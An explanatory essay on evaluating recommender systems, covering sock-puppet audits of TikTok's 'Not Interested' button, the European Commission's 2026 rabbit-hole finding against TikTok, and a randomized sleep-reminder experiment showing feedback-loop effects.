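Explanations need testing too, since a recommender can suggest the same phone after an accidental click but give a different reason for it. In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) altered the histories of 20 simulated shoppers by adding random items, shuffling the order, mixing in unfamiliar categories, replacing old interests or deleting details. Four language models explained the same recommendation before and after each change. The explanations had an average similarity of 0.51, where 1 means identical.

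That figure is probably weak evidence about the effect of altering the histories. Language models often word an answer differently when asked the same question twice, and the study reports no comparison between two explanations of an unchanged history. Average similarity was also almost the same for the mildest changes (0.533) and the most severe (0.524). The measure compares words and phrasing, so harmless rewording lowers the score, as does correctly mentioning a new interest.

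Rankings from language models have the same problem. *Metamorphic Evaluation of ChatGPT as a Recommender System* (2024) found that ChatGPT's recommendations could change between identical requests, so the researchers first looked for prompt and list lengths that gave consistent results. According to *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), leaving out a user's history or an item's description can change both the ranking and its uncertainty score. A test should therefore check whether the system becomes less certain when it has less information.

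### Whether synthetic profiles resemble real ones

Betello's random fake users choose from the whole catalogue with equal probability, which few people or competent attackers would do. Those who favour popular films look more like ordinary customers. In MovieLens-100K, popular films made up 5.73 per cent of recommendations without fake users, 5.68 per cent with fake users who favoured popular films and 5.45 per cent with those who favoured unpopular ones. None of the fake users tries to promote a particular item, so these small changes show how the models handle aimless activity rather than a planned attack.

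More detailed simulations do not necessarily solve the problem. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026) gives each simulated user a personality, a set of consumer values and a gap between real and ideal tastes. The study compared the simulated behaviour with real activity logs, which did not record users' personalities. The results can therefore show that a simulated cautious shopper behaves consistently, but not that real cautious shoppers behave that way.

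Synthetic users have an advantage over real logs because the tester knows what the users want. In ClawRec, each user has a profile that the recommender never sees, so the tester can check whether the recommender inferred it correctly.

Testers can combine the two by altering real histories in known ways. If they merge the records of two real people, they know who watched each item and can check whether both still get suitable recommendations. To simulate a child using an adult's account, they could add real children's records instead of made-up cartoon viewing. *Online Music Listening Culture of Kids and Adolescents* (2019) studied Last.fm users aged 6 to 18 and found that their tastes differed substantially from adults' and varied by age and country, so a single "child" profile would miss most of that variation.

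Merged histories only approximate shared accounts, because family members influence each other's choices, watch some things together and react to recommendations meant for someone else. An offline test cannot reproduce those reactions, which is one reason researchers also audit live platforms.

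## Telling TikTok to stop: an audit with cloned accounts

Researchers often audit live platforms with sock-puppet accounts. A script controls what each account watches, likes or skips, and the researchers record what the platform recommends. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used such accounts to find out what happens when someone asks TikTok to stop showing a topic. They tested what the "Not Interested" button does for the person who presses it, whereas the experiment on Kuaishou data dealt with groups who use such a button to change other people's feeds.

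### What scripted accounts can show

Real users' records reflect many causes at once. Someone who presses "Not Interested" on a cooking video may also have started watching more football that week, and either change could reduce the number of recipes in the feed. With a script, researchers can change one thing at a time and repeat the experiment. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 such experiments in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.

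An earlier audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), tested the equivalent button on YouTube. In August 2022 it ran 139 accounts that each watched 40 videos on one political or anti-religious topic. Each account then tried one way of removing the topic, 40 times in a row. Pressing "Not interested" cut the topic's share of the homepage by 88 per cent on average. Deleting videos from the watch history cut it by 77 per cent and "Don't recommend channel" by 49 per cent, while the share rose by 32 per cent for accounts that only refreshed the page. None of the methods significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video.

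Liu and colleagues also surveyed American adults and estimated that 44 per cent of YouTube users did not know the "Not interested" button existed. People who had used both buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" as more effective, but the audit found that "Not interested" worked better. The audit ended once the accounts had tried to remove the topic, so it did not test whether the topic would come back.

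### Copying a viewing history

If an account that presses "Not Interested" on cooking videos then sees fewer of them than an account that skips them, the button may be the reason. But the second account may also have received more cooking videos by chance early on and watched them, which led TikTok to recommend still more.

Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem by cloning accounts. They trained one account, then sent TikTok the same record of watched and skipped videos for several new accounts. The clones therefore differed only in what their scripts did next.

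To check that the cloning worked, the researchers trained an account on cooking and cloned it four times. They retrieved the next 200 videos TikTok had lined up for each account without watching any, so that the check would not alter the feeds. All four clones had far more cooking videos than three new accounts and did not differ significantly from the original or from each other.

The check could detect only fairly large differences between accounts. If 30 per cent of the videos were about cooking, two accounts would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 99 per cent level. Cloned accounts can also receive different videos because TikTok's recommendations are partly random, so the researchers ran two clones with each behaviour when they compared ways of showing disinterest.

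### Training a feed, then rejecting the topic

In the first phase, one account per topic searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched the first 25 results. It then went through 200 videos in the "For You" feed, watching those on its topic to the end and skipping the others within two seconds. The cooking account received 89 videos about cooking, the betting account 89 about sports betting and the fitness account 76 about fitness. Accounts that skipped everything received 17 cooking videos out of 200, and three each about fitness and sports betting.

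The second phase tested ways to reverse this, at first only for cooking. Two clones kept watching cooking videos, two skipped everything and two marked cooking videos as "Not Interested". Cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for the accounts that kept watching, 16 per cent for those that skipped and 4.75 per cent for those that used "Not Interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of accounts with no interest in cooking. The accounts that kept watching saw less cooking than in the first phase, when it made up 44.5 per cent of the feed, perhaps because cloning did not copy the 25 videos watched from search.

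The accounts that used the button watched each cooking video before marking it, so they sent TikTok two conflicting signals. The explicit signal outweighed the other. The effect might be even stronger for a person who presses the button immediately.

Kaplan and colleagues then repeated the comparison between skipping and the button five times for each topic. The button reduced on-topic videos significantly more than skipping in 10 of the 15 runs, and there was no significant difference in the other five. The button is worth using but hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

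### The relapse phase

In the third phase, one skipping account and one button-pressing account in each run began watching the topic again, while their twins carried on as before. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse if, over the next 200 videos, the account that had resumed watching received significantly more on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Button beat skipping (phase 2) | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after "Not Interested" |
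|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

According to the paper's abstract, many accounts' feeds were "dominated" by the topic again, but a relapse by this definition can be much milder. If the twin received five on-topic videos out of 200, the other account needed only 17, or 8.5 per cent, to count as a relapse. With 16 it would not have counted, despite receiving more than three times as many as the twin. The counts therefore show how often the researchers could detect a difference, not how large it was.

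The results also rest on few runs. Relapse occurred in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in 5 of 15 after using the button. If the two signals were equally good at preventing relapse and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The runs were not fully independent, because Kaplan and colleagues ran the first phase only once per topic. All five cooking runs, for example, started from copies of the same viewing history, so they show how TikTok's response to one history can vary, but not how it varies between people.

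Sports betting may have relapsed less often because betting videos are rare in an ordinary feed, and an account can only start watching a topic again if the feed still shows some of it. Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because fitness videos were just as rare in the first-phase baseline and fitness relapsed in four of five runs after skipping. With so few runs, the difference may also be chance, so it doesn't necessarily mean that TikTok treats gambling more cautiously.

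### The accounts had started watching again

Press reports often describe the result as if unwanted videos return when a user just stops pressing the button. Northeastern Global News, the university's own news site, wrote in *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* that such videos may reappear "within minutes after stopping". The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus.hu made the same claim in June 2026, in *Pár perc alatt elbukhat a TikTok „Nem érdekel” gombja*. The abstract suggests this reading, because it says the topic returned once accounts "cease to indicate disinterest".

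But in the relapse phase, the accounts stopped pressing the button and also watched every video they identified as on topic. No account stopped pressing without also watching these videos, so the experiment cannot show what would happen to a user who only stopped pressing.

The researchers could have tested this by leaving some accounts unused for a day, a week or a month after the last press, and then retrieving the next 200 videos without watching them, as they did when they checked the clones. If the topic had returned by then, new viewing could not have been the cause.

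### Forgotten or outweighed

A relapse after "Not Interested" could mean that TikTok discarded the instruction, or that it kept the instruction but gave more weight to the new viewing. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Gradual forgetting is not a very convincing explanation, because the second and third phases of each run took place on the same day, leaving only hours for the instruction to lose its force. There were also fewer relapses after the button was used, which suggests that the instruction still had some effect, although the difference may be due to chance.

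New viewing alone may be enough to fill a feed that quickly. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran 42 automated accounts in the summer of 2024 and estimated when TikTok began to favour each account's interest. This took an average of 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. An account with no history could therefore develop an interest within the 200 videos of a relapse phase, so a relapse could occur even if TikTok had kept no record of the old interest. The comparison is rough because these accounts also liked each matching video and followed its creator, which probably shifted their feeds faster than watching alone would have.

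A better test would add a new account that starts watching cooking videos on the same day as the account that had rejected them. If the new account's feed filled with cooking sooner, the old instruction would still be having an effect. If both feeds filled at the same speed, the instruction would have no measurable lasting effect. If the feed of the account that had rejected cooking filled sooner, TikTok must have kept some record of its original interest despite the instruction. The baseline accounts of Kaplan and colleagues cannot provide this comparison because they skipped every video.

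### What someone quitting gambling would want

For cooking videos, a recommender can reasonably respond to new behaviour. Someone who was tired of recipes in March may want them again in April, and it would be annoying if one old button press kept recipes out of their feed.

Someone who is trying to stop gambling may want the opposite. They may press "Not Interested" because they know they will find betting videos hard to resist. If they later watch one to the end, that is a misleading signal, and the button is of little use to them if that signal overrides it.

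A single button cannot meet both needs unless the platform knows which one the user has. Trattner argues that showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and that platforms should say which of these each control does. A "show less" setting could adapt to later viewing. A pause or an exclusion should last until its stated end or until the user deliberately changes it, and reading one related article should not cancel it. By this standard, the relapses on TikTok would be acceptable if the user had asked for "show less" but not if the user had asked for an exclusion.

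TikTok offers some of these choices separately. In June 2025, it introduced Manage Topics, which lets people see more or less of over 10 popular topics but "won't eliminate any topics entirely" (TikTok, 2025). Its keyword filters restrict videos that contain words the user has listed. Filters may suit someone avoiding gambling better because they apply a rule instead of weighing the user's request against what they watch. But a filter for "betting" could miss a video that mentions only a "parlay", a bet that combines several predictions. Kaplan and colleagues did not test either tool.

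Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't work as labelled is a "dark pattern", or deceptive design, and violates the Digital Services Act. The audit gives only limited support for applying this to TikTok. The button did reduce the unwanted topic, and whether the topic's later return makes the button deceptive depends on how long users could reasonably expect the effect to last.

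The law does not settle that question in general. According to Trattner, Article 27 of the act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them, and Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer an option without profiling. Neither article creates a general duty to offer a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further and recommend that feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission considers them when it assesses compliance.

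Users can rarely check whether a control works. In October 2026 a court unsealed allegations by New York's attorney general that in 2023 TikTok gave thousands of users a non-working version of "Algo Refresh", a tool for resetting recommendations. The lawsuit also alleges that the working version reset recommendations only temporarily (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). TikTok said that it regularly tests new features, as most companies do, and has broadly denied New York's allegations in court.

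Such tests could also affect audits. If a platform assigns two clones to different versions of a feature, their feeds may differ for reasons unrelated to their scripts. Running many clones of each behaviour would help reveal this, but two are too few.

### How much of the feed an interest takes over

The accounts in Baumann and colleagues' study never tried to reject a topic, so the study is better evidence of what continued interest does to a feed. Most accounts ran for about a week and watched around 3,000 videos each. Gaming made up 67.4 per cent of the videos for accounts that showed interest in it, and food made up 52.3 per cent for the food accounts. About a third of the gaming feed and nearly half of the food feed therefore remained off topic, even with strong and consistent signals.

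Some accounts had both interests and responded to both in the same way, but in a model fitted to their feeds, gaming took up 49 per cent and food only 18 per cent. Baumann and colleagues suggest several reasons for gaming's advantage, including a larger supply of videos and clearer labels. In their preprint, they call the difference a sign of "topic-specific biases", but the phrase does not appear in the abstract of the version published in EPJ Data Science, *Dynamics of algorithmic content amplification on TikTok* (2026).

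The researchers measured diversity by dividing the number of different hashtags an account saw by the total number. Accounts that received more on-topic videos saw less variety, with correlations (where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship) of −0.92 for gaming, −0.80 for food and −0.71 for both.

Part of this relationship follows from the measure itself. Suppose every video has seven hashtags, all gaming videos share the same three, and every other hashtag appears only once. In a feed of 100 videos, distinct hashtags make up 88 per cent of the total if 30 videos are about gaming, but only 70 per cent if 70 are. The result shows that a feed with more of one topic is more repetitive, but not that TikTok also narrows the rest of the feed.

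The audit also lacks a neutral comparison. Baumann and colleagues tried to run accounts with no interests, but TikTok detected and removed them. They instead compared each topic's share of the feed with its share before the feed began to adapt and with its share for accounts that had the other interest. Kaplan and colleagues ran neutral accounts, but these skipped every video within two seconds, which isn't typical of viewers.

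### Labels, scripts and people

Both teams used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old language model, to decide which videos were on topic. They gave it text such as descriptions and hashtags, not the videos themselves. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong, using two TikTok videos tagged "#reddye", one about hair dye and the other about food colouring.

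Kaplan and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of four human raters. The model missed about 21 per cent of the cooking videos but rarely labelled other videos as cooking. A rough correction based on the published error rates raises the cooking share from 30.5 to about 38 per cent for continued watching and from 4.75 to about 5 per cent after "Not Interested", so the main comparison holds. But the raters saw the same text as the model, so the check doesn't show how well the labels matched the videos themselves. The errors also affected the experiment itself, because an account that was supposed to watch cooking videos skipped any that the model missed.

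The scripts were far more consistent than people are. They responded to every video they recognised as on topic, whereas most people in De Toni and colleagues' Kuaishou data never flagged a video. The accounts that rejected a topic also showed no interest in anything else. A real person who is tired of cooking would probably watch other videos, which would give TikTok something else to recommend and might make a relapse less likely.

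Most users also have much longer histories than these accounts. Masood and colleagues observed 68 people using TikTok and analysed donated histories covering 2.65 million videos. They found that recommendations did not reflect likes and shares the person had just made. This can be consistent with the audits, because one like is a tiny part of a long history, while 200 videos made up most or all of a cloned account's history. An established user may therefore have to press "Not Interested" for longer before the feed changes, and a brief return to the topic may matter less.

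The results may also be out of date in the United States. Kaplan and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American operations. It plans to retrain the recommendation algorithm on data from American users, according to Backstage's *Cracking the Code*.

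## Distress read as interest: the European Commission's 2026 finding on TikTok

The accounts in the TikTok audit were scripted to watch videos about cooking, fitness and betting. Real people also watch videos that upset them, and a recommender that learns from watch time may respond by showing them more. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act for this reason. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, endlessly showing people videos about sadness, isolation or body image can be harmful, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

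### The finding and the evidence behind it

TikTok uses engagement, such as watching and liking, to personalise the feed. According to the Commission's press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the system treats repeated viewing of potentially triggering videos, for example about weight loss, as "positive signs of interest". The Commission found that TikTok did not adequately assess how its recommender may lead people into "rabbit holes" of such videos, and that its safeguards do not work well enough. These faults correspond to the duties in Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA.

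Officials described three of those safeguards to journalists (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They said TikTok's "dispersion" system, which breaks up runs of similar videos, is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that the "Not Interested" button stops working after a while.

The audits with scripted accounts make the last two claims plausible. TikTok learned those accounts' interests so quickly that a heavy user could rebuild an old feed within a day of refreshing it. Accounts that had used the button to reject a topic sometimes saw it return after they watched it again.

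The Commission also says that the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less. Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite while their accounts kept using the button. Both results could be right, because their audit dates from early 2025 and did not cover distressing themes.

The investigators obtained internal TikTok documents and examined about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, from trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". They keep their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, so outsiders cannot check how they selected the videos or how often an ordinary user sees a long run of them.

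TikTok had already identified the risk in its 2025 risk assessment, which *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines. Using the term "Concentrated Content", TikTok accepted that repeated viewing may harm well-being even if every video follows its rules. But it gave a single set of ratings to a broad category that also includes extended use and social comparison. It rated the risk for that category as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

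The evidence for the lower rating included removals of videos that broke the rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that follow the rules, so removals are not evidence of whether it works. TikTok also does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates, and it measures its user controls by how many people adopt them, not by how the feed changes. The safeguards may still work, but these figures cannot justify a lower rating for repeated exposure.

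### TikTok's reply and the next steps

Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. In the remarks Chan quotes, the company did not identify any specific errors.

TikTok can now inspect the investigation file and reply in writing. The Commission will also consult the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine TikTok. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make its controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly.

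The Commission issued two other preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. In February it objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it objected to public accounts for minors. November's finding is the fifth in the proceedings, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), and the proceedings have had no far-reaching consequences for the company so far.

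### Four reasons to watch the same video

Suppose four people watch the same video about extreme dieting to the end.

| Reason | Who is watching | What would serve that person |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | A nutrition student who follows diet trends | More on the subject |
| Worry | A father who fears that his daughter is copying the diet | Advice on how to talk to her |
| Compulsion | A woman with a history of an eating disorder who finds it hard to look away | A break from the subject |
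| Search for help | A teenager who wants to stop dieting | Stories of recovery and a way to reach support |

The log contains the same entry for all four. A system trained to predict viewing would recommend another diet video to each of them, and all four might watch it, which would make the prediction correct. But if viewing is treated as evidence of what the person wants, it is a misleading signal in three of the four cases. A more accurate model would not correct this, and might get better at finding videos that the woman cannot resist.

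Denoising is unlikely to help either, because distressed viewing can make up most of a user's record and so would not stand out as noise. A system that mistakes distress for interest would even score better on an accuracy test.

To decide whether to recommend another video, a platform would need to know how many viewers want more and how much it hurts the others. Let q be the share who want more. Suppose that another video is worth 1 to each of them and costs each of the others h. The average value is then

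q − (1 − q) × h.

For a cooking video with q = 0.95 and h = 0.2, this comes to 0.94. For a diet video with q = 0.7 and h = 3, it is −0.2, even though most viewers want more. These numbers are invented. Both videos could have the same watch time, so a platform can't work out q or h from it. The platform could estimate q by asking a sample of viewers whether they wanted more.

Other records might help to identify compulsion, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. In its February finding, the Commission said TikTok had disregarded both. Neither is conclusive. For example, a person who watches at three in the morning may work night shifts.

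### From repeated viewing to harm

According to the argument that this mistake harms people, those in distress watch videos about distress, the feed then shows them far more of these videos than they would otherwise see, and the additional viewing makes them feel worse.

The scripted accounts changed their feeds within a few hundred videos, which is good evidence that the feed responds to viewing. But those accounts watched videos on topics such as cooking and gaming. The response to sad videos could be weaker if dispersion has any effect.

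The most detailed public record of exposure concerns Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok later reviewed the videos he had seen in his last two weeks, and *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report on that confidential review. He saw 7,563 videos, or about 540 a day. About 73 per cent (nearly 400 a day) had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but followed TikTok's rules, and almost 10 per cent (about 50 a day) broke the rules.

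This record shows how concentrated a feed can become, but it cannot establish what caused his death, how he would have felt with a different feed, or how common such feeds are.

Comparing many users would not establish cause either, because distress can lead people to sad videos. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are already depressed, and that half of them have a feed full of sad videos, compared with a tenth of the other 900. Then 50 of the 140 users with such a feed are depressed (36 per cent), compared with 50 of the remaining 860 (6 per cent). Depression is six times as common among users with sad feeds, although the feeds have not made anyone depressed.

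Random assignment avoids this problem, and TikTok could have used it. In 2021 it changed its algorithm to reduce repeated exposure to harmful themes. It kept about 10 per cent of its American users, or 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year, and Nasca was one of them. According to Novak Jones, New York's lawsuit alleges that TikTok chose these users at random. If so, a difference in well-being between the two groups would have been strong evidence that repetition causes harm.

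TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", meaning how well the app keeps people using it. New York also alleges that TikTok's 2023 tests of the non-working "Algo Refresh" tool compared time on the site and the effect on advertising revenue. A product manager reportedly objected that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature intended to give users transparency and control.

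Withholding a safeguard from some users can be the best way to test whether it works, but TikTok's control group of 15 million people was far larger than such a test needs. If a fifth of users reported low mood in a survey, about 25,000 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect a change of one percentage point. The control group was 600 times that size. Two American senators asked the company why it had included minors, as Reddick (2026) reports in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*. When Bloomberg asked about the document, TikTok said it continues to invest significantly in safety and removes content that violates its rules.

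The claim that repeated viewing worsens well-being is the least certain part of the public case against TikTok. A Commission official said that chains of hundreds or even thousands of similar videos harm people's mental well-being. The psychologists and psychiatrists who helped the investigators can judge whether such harm is likely, but that judgment does not measure how large the harm is. It may still be enough for the legal case, because the Commission does not have to prove that the feed made a particular person ill.

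### How restricted items reach children

The diet videos that the Commission examined were not restricted items, because no rule kept them out of anyone's feed. When a restricted item does reach a child, the failure can have four causes, and each needs a different remedy:

- **A wrong inference about taste.** A child may watch violent videos out of fear, which raises the score of the next one. As long as the filter works, this mistake can only lead to too many permitted videos, as with the 73 per cent in Nasca's feed.
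- **A wrong age.** In its risk assessment, TikTok defines "Younger Users" as those with a declared age of 13 to 17. If a 14-year-old claims to be 19, a filter that relies on declared age treats the child as an adult.
- **A wrong label.** A filter can't remove a violent video that carries the label "comedy". The rule-breaking videos in Nasca's feed may be examples of this, but the published figures do not show whether TikTok had failed to recognise them or had failed to act.
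- **A missing filter.** TikTok allows the feed to recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds with public accounts to any other user, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026). Even if TikTok knows the creator's age and labels the video correctly, no rule stops the recommendation. Here the minor is the person on screen, and the Commission wants TikTok to stop recommending such videos.

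These faults combine. Suppose a platform has the right age for 90 per cent of children and the right label for 95 per cent of restricted videos, and the two kinds of error are independent. Even a filter that never malfunctions would stop only 85.5 per cent (0.90 × 0.95) of the restricted videos the system selects for children.

Some items are dangerous only in combination. Suppose a shop sells two cleaning products that are safe separately but release a toxic gas when mixed. Many customers buy both, so the shop recommends one on the other's page. The purchase data are accurate, the customers are adults and both labels are correct, so a filter that checks one product at a time finds nothing wrong.

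The shop needs a rule about pairs of products. A catalogue of 50,000 products contains about 1.25 billion pairs, too many for people to review, but sorting the products into 200 hazard classes leaves only about 20,000 pairs of classes to check. A feed full of diet videos poses a similar problem, because each video may be acceptable while the sequence is harmful.

### What the remedies would cost

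Hard filters are the best remedy for items that a platform can define clearly and should never show to a particular group. They work poorly for sad videos, because a filter that removed every video about depression would also take recovery stories away from people looking for help.

Limits on repetition suit permitted videos better, but they can still let many through. At Nasca's rate of viewing, a limit of one video in ten would allow 54 videos on these themes a day. The system also has to recognise the theme. If it missed a fifth of such videos in a feed like his, the missed ones would make up about 15 per cent of the feed, bringing the total to about a quarter when added to the 10 per cent the limit allows. A limit could also interrupt a run of recovery videos that was helping someone, unless the system could tell them apart from the harmful ones.

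Age checks address a different fault. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act already requires platforms open to minors to provide a high level of safety, and guidelines from July 2025 cover changes to recommenders, as Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*. In September 2026 the Commission proposed going further with the KIDS Act. It would set a minimum age of 15 for opening an account and allow children from 13 to use "mini accounts" run by their parents for up to one hour a day, as Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to approve it. Dreyer, in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, notes that the age limit is only a small part of a draft with more than 40 articles, which also sets fairly specific rules for how services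 establish a user's age.

If 10 per cent of a million accounts belonged to children under 15, an age check that flagged 90 per cent of them and 5 per cent of everyone else would find 90,000 children and miss 10,000. It would also wrongly flag 45,000 older users, who might then have to show identification. The minimum age would not have covered Nasca, who was 16, and it does not help the vulnerable adults whom the Commission also wants to protect.

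The most direct remedy is to give users' stated wishes more weight than watch time. But many people state very few, like the majority of Kuaishou users who never flagged a video. Without watch time, a system would know little about these users and might show them whatever was popular. Likes would not fill the gap, because people in distress can like sad videos too, and the Commission includes likes among the signals that TikTok misinterprets.

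The KIDS Act would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Unless the final law sets a minimum weight for other signals, a platform might comply by adding an occasional survey answer to a score that still consists almost entirely of watch time.

A platform could instead keep using watch time for subjects such as cooking, but ignore it for themes such as dieting and self-harm and recommend more of those only if the user asked. The woman who finds diet videos hard to look away from would no longer receive more just because she had watched one, though the nutrition student would have to press a button to get more. The platform would still have to label the themes correctly, but it would not have to guess who is in distress, which would itself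 mean collecting sensitive information about people's health.

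## A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing: feedback loops measured

A platform that tries to protect its users also changes the data its recommender learns from. In 2022 a large Chinese short-video platform promoted videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed, and late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, attribute the rise to a feedback loop in which people responded to the reminders and the recommender learned from their responses.

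### When a loop amplifies an error

In a simple model of a feedback loop, a type of video makes up 10 per cent of the feed until a burst of bought likes lifts it to 20 per cent. All later signals are genuine. In each round, the platform sets the type's next share in proportion to its current share times its response rate, which is how often people watch or like videos of that type when they see them.

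| Response to this type, compared with other videos | Share after ten rounds, no boost | Share after ten rounds, one boost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 20% |
| 1.2 times as high | 41% | 61% |
| Other videos draw 1.2 times its response | 2% | 4% |

The boost raises the ratio of this type to everything else from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Every later round multiplies the boosted and unboosted ratios by the same number, so the boosted ratio stays 2.25 times as large. If people respond to this type at the same rate as to everything else, the error persists. If they like it better than average, the boost brings forward growth that would have happened anyway, and after 20 rounds the type's share is 91 per cent with the boost and 81 per cent without it. If they like it less, honest responses remove most of the excess share.

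A false boost does far more damage if exposure changes how people respond, for instance because they trust videos with high view counts or grow used to a genre. Suppose the type draws 0.9 times the response of other videos while its share is below 15 per cent, and 1.1 times above that. After ten rounds, its share falls to 4 per cent without the boost but rises to 39 per cent with it.

### One boosted video

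The platform in the experiment has over 400 million daily users. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day and spends 1.8 hours on the app. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded the reminders, telling viewers in a friendly tone that it was late. Most of the reminders were under 30 seconds long.

From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform added a fixed bonus to the ranking score of these reminders for a random 10 per cent of its users. The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it could add at most one video to the roughly 3,000 that a typical user received during the campaign. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest.

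The bonus did not guarantee that a reminder would appear. About 18.5 per cent of treated users received one, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group, whose feeds could still include the videos based on their ordinary scores. Total use rose by 2.18 per cent across the whole treated group, including users who never received a reminder. That is a little over two minutes a day, based on the platform's average of 1.8 hours.

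If the whole difference came from people who received a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use rose by 93 per cent and their total use by 13.5 per cent. These effects are very large for one short video, which is a good reason to look for a cause beyond the video and to repeat the experiment.

The reminder may have worked as intended for some people. Among users who had not opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2.4 per cent lower in the treated group. This is weak evidence despite the large number of users, because the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

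### Signs that the recommender learned

The effect continued after the campaign ended. The table shows the difference in weekly use between the groups. For the campaign week, these figures are slightly lower than those from the daily data.

| | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-night use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No significant difference |

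The bonus was no longer active in those later weeks, so something else must have sustained the difference. Luo and colleagues point to the feed, which changed well beyond celebrity videos. Over the next eight weeks, the shares of games and anime in treated users' recommendations were 3.9 and 2.5 per cent higher than in the control group, while the shares of books and cars were 2.4 and 1.8 per cent lower. Categories gained more if, before the experiment, they had often appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos. One would expect this pattern if the system had updated its estimates of users' tastes.

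These are relative changes, and the absolute changes are tiny. Games went from 3.92 to about 4.07 per cent of recommendations. Celebrity entertainment, the category the campaign promoted, went from 2.03 to about 2.04 per cent, and seven other categories gained more in relative terms. This does not fit well with the claim that the system had been showing people too few celebrity videos. But the averages include many treated users who never received a reminder, so the change for those who did was probably about six times as large.

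Luo and colleagues also expected the largest change among people who previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system's predictions about them would have been least certain. The estimates follow that pattern, with celebrity content rising by 1.7 per cent in the middle fifth of users and not at all in the fifth who already received the most. But the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

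The lasting difference between the groups must come from individual users' records, because if the platform had learned from the campaign that celebrity videos do well in general, it would have shown more of them to the control group too. The bonus added at most one video to each user's record. One response can matter if it leads the platform to include a few similar videos in the next batch and the user watches those as well, which is the loop in the simple model with an above-average response rate.

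### Other explanations

The reminder might have persuaded people that late-night viewing is enjoyable, or drawn their attention to the app. Luo and colleagues argue that such effects would fade quickly and would not change the feed across 38 categories. However, about half of the late-night effect disappeared within a week, so a short-lived reaction may have occurred alongside a longer one.

A stronger alternative explanation is that the message worked as advertising. A friendly message from a famous actor may make people want more celebrity videos, and the recommender would then be following a change in taste. To test this, Luo and colleagues measured what the platform showed separately from how often people watched it. In the eight weeks after the campaign, for example, treated users received 6.8 per cent more game videos and played 8.8 per cent more, so they watched a slightly larger fraction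 of those they received.

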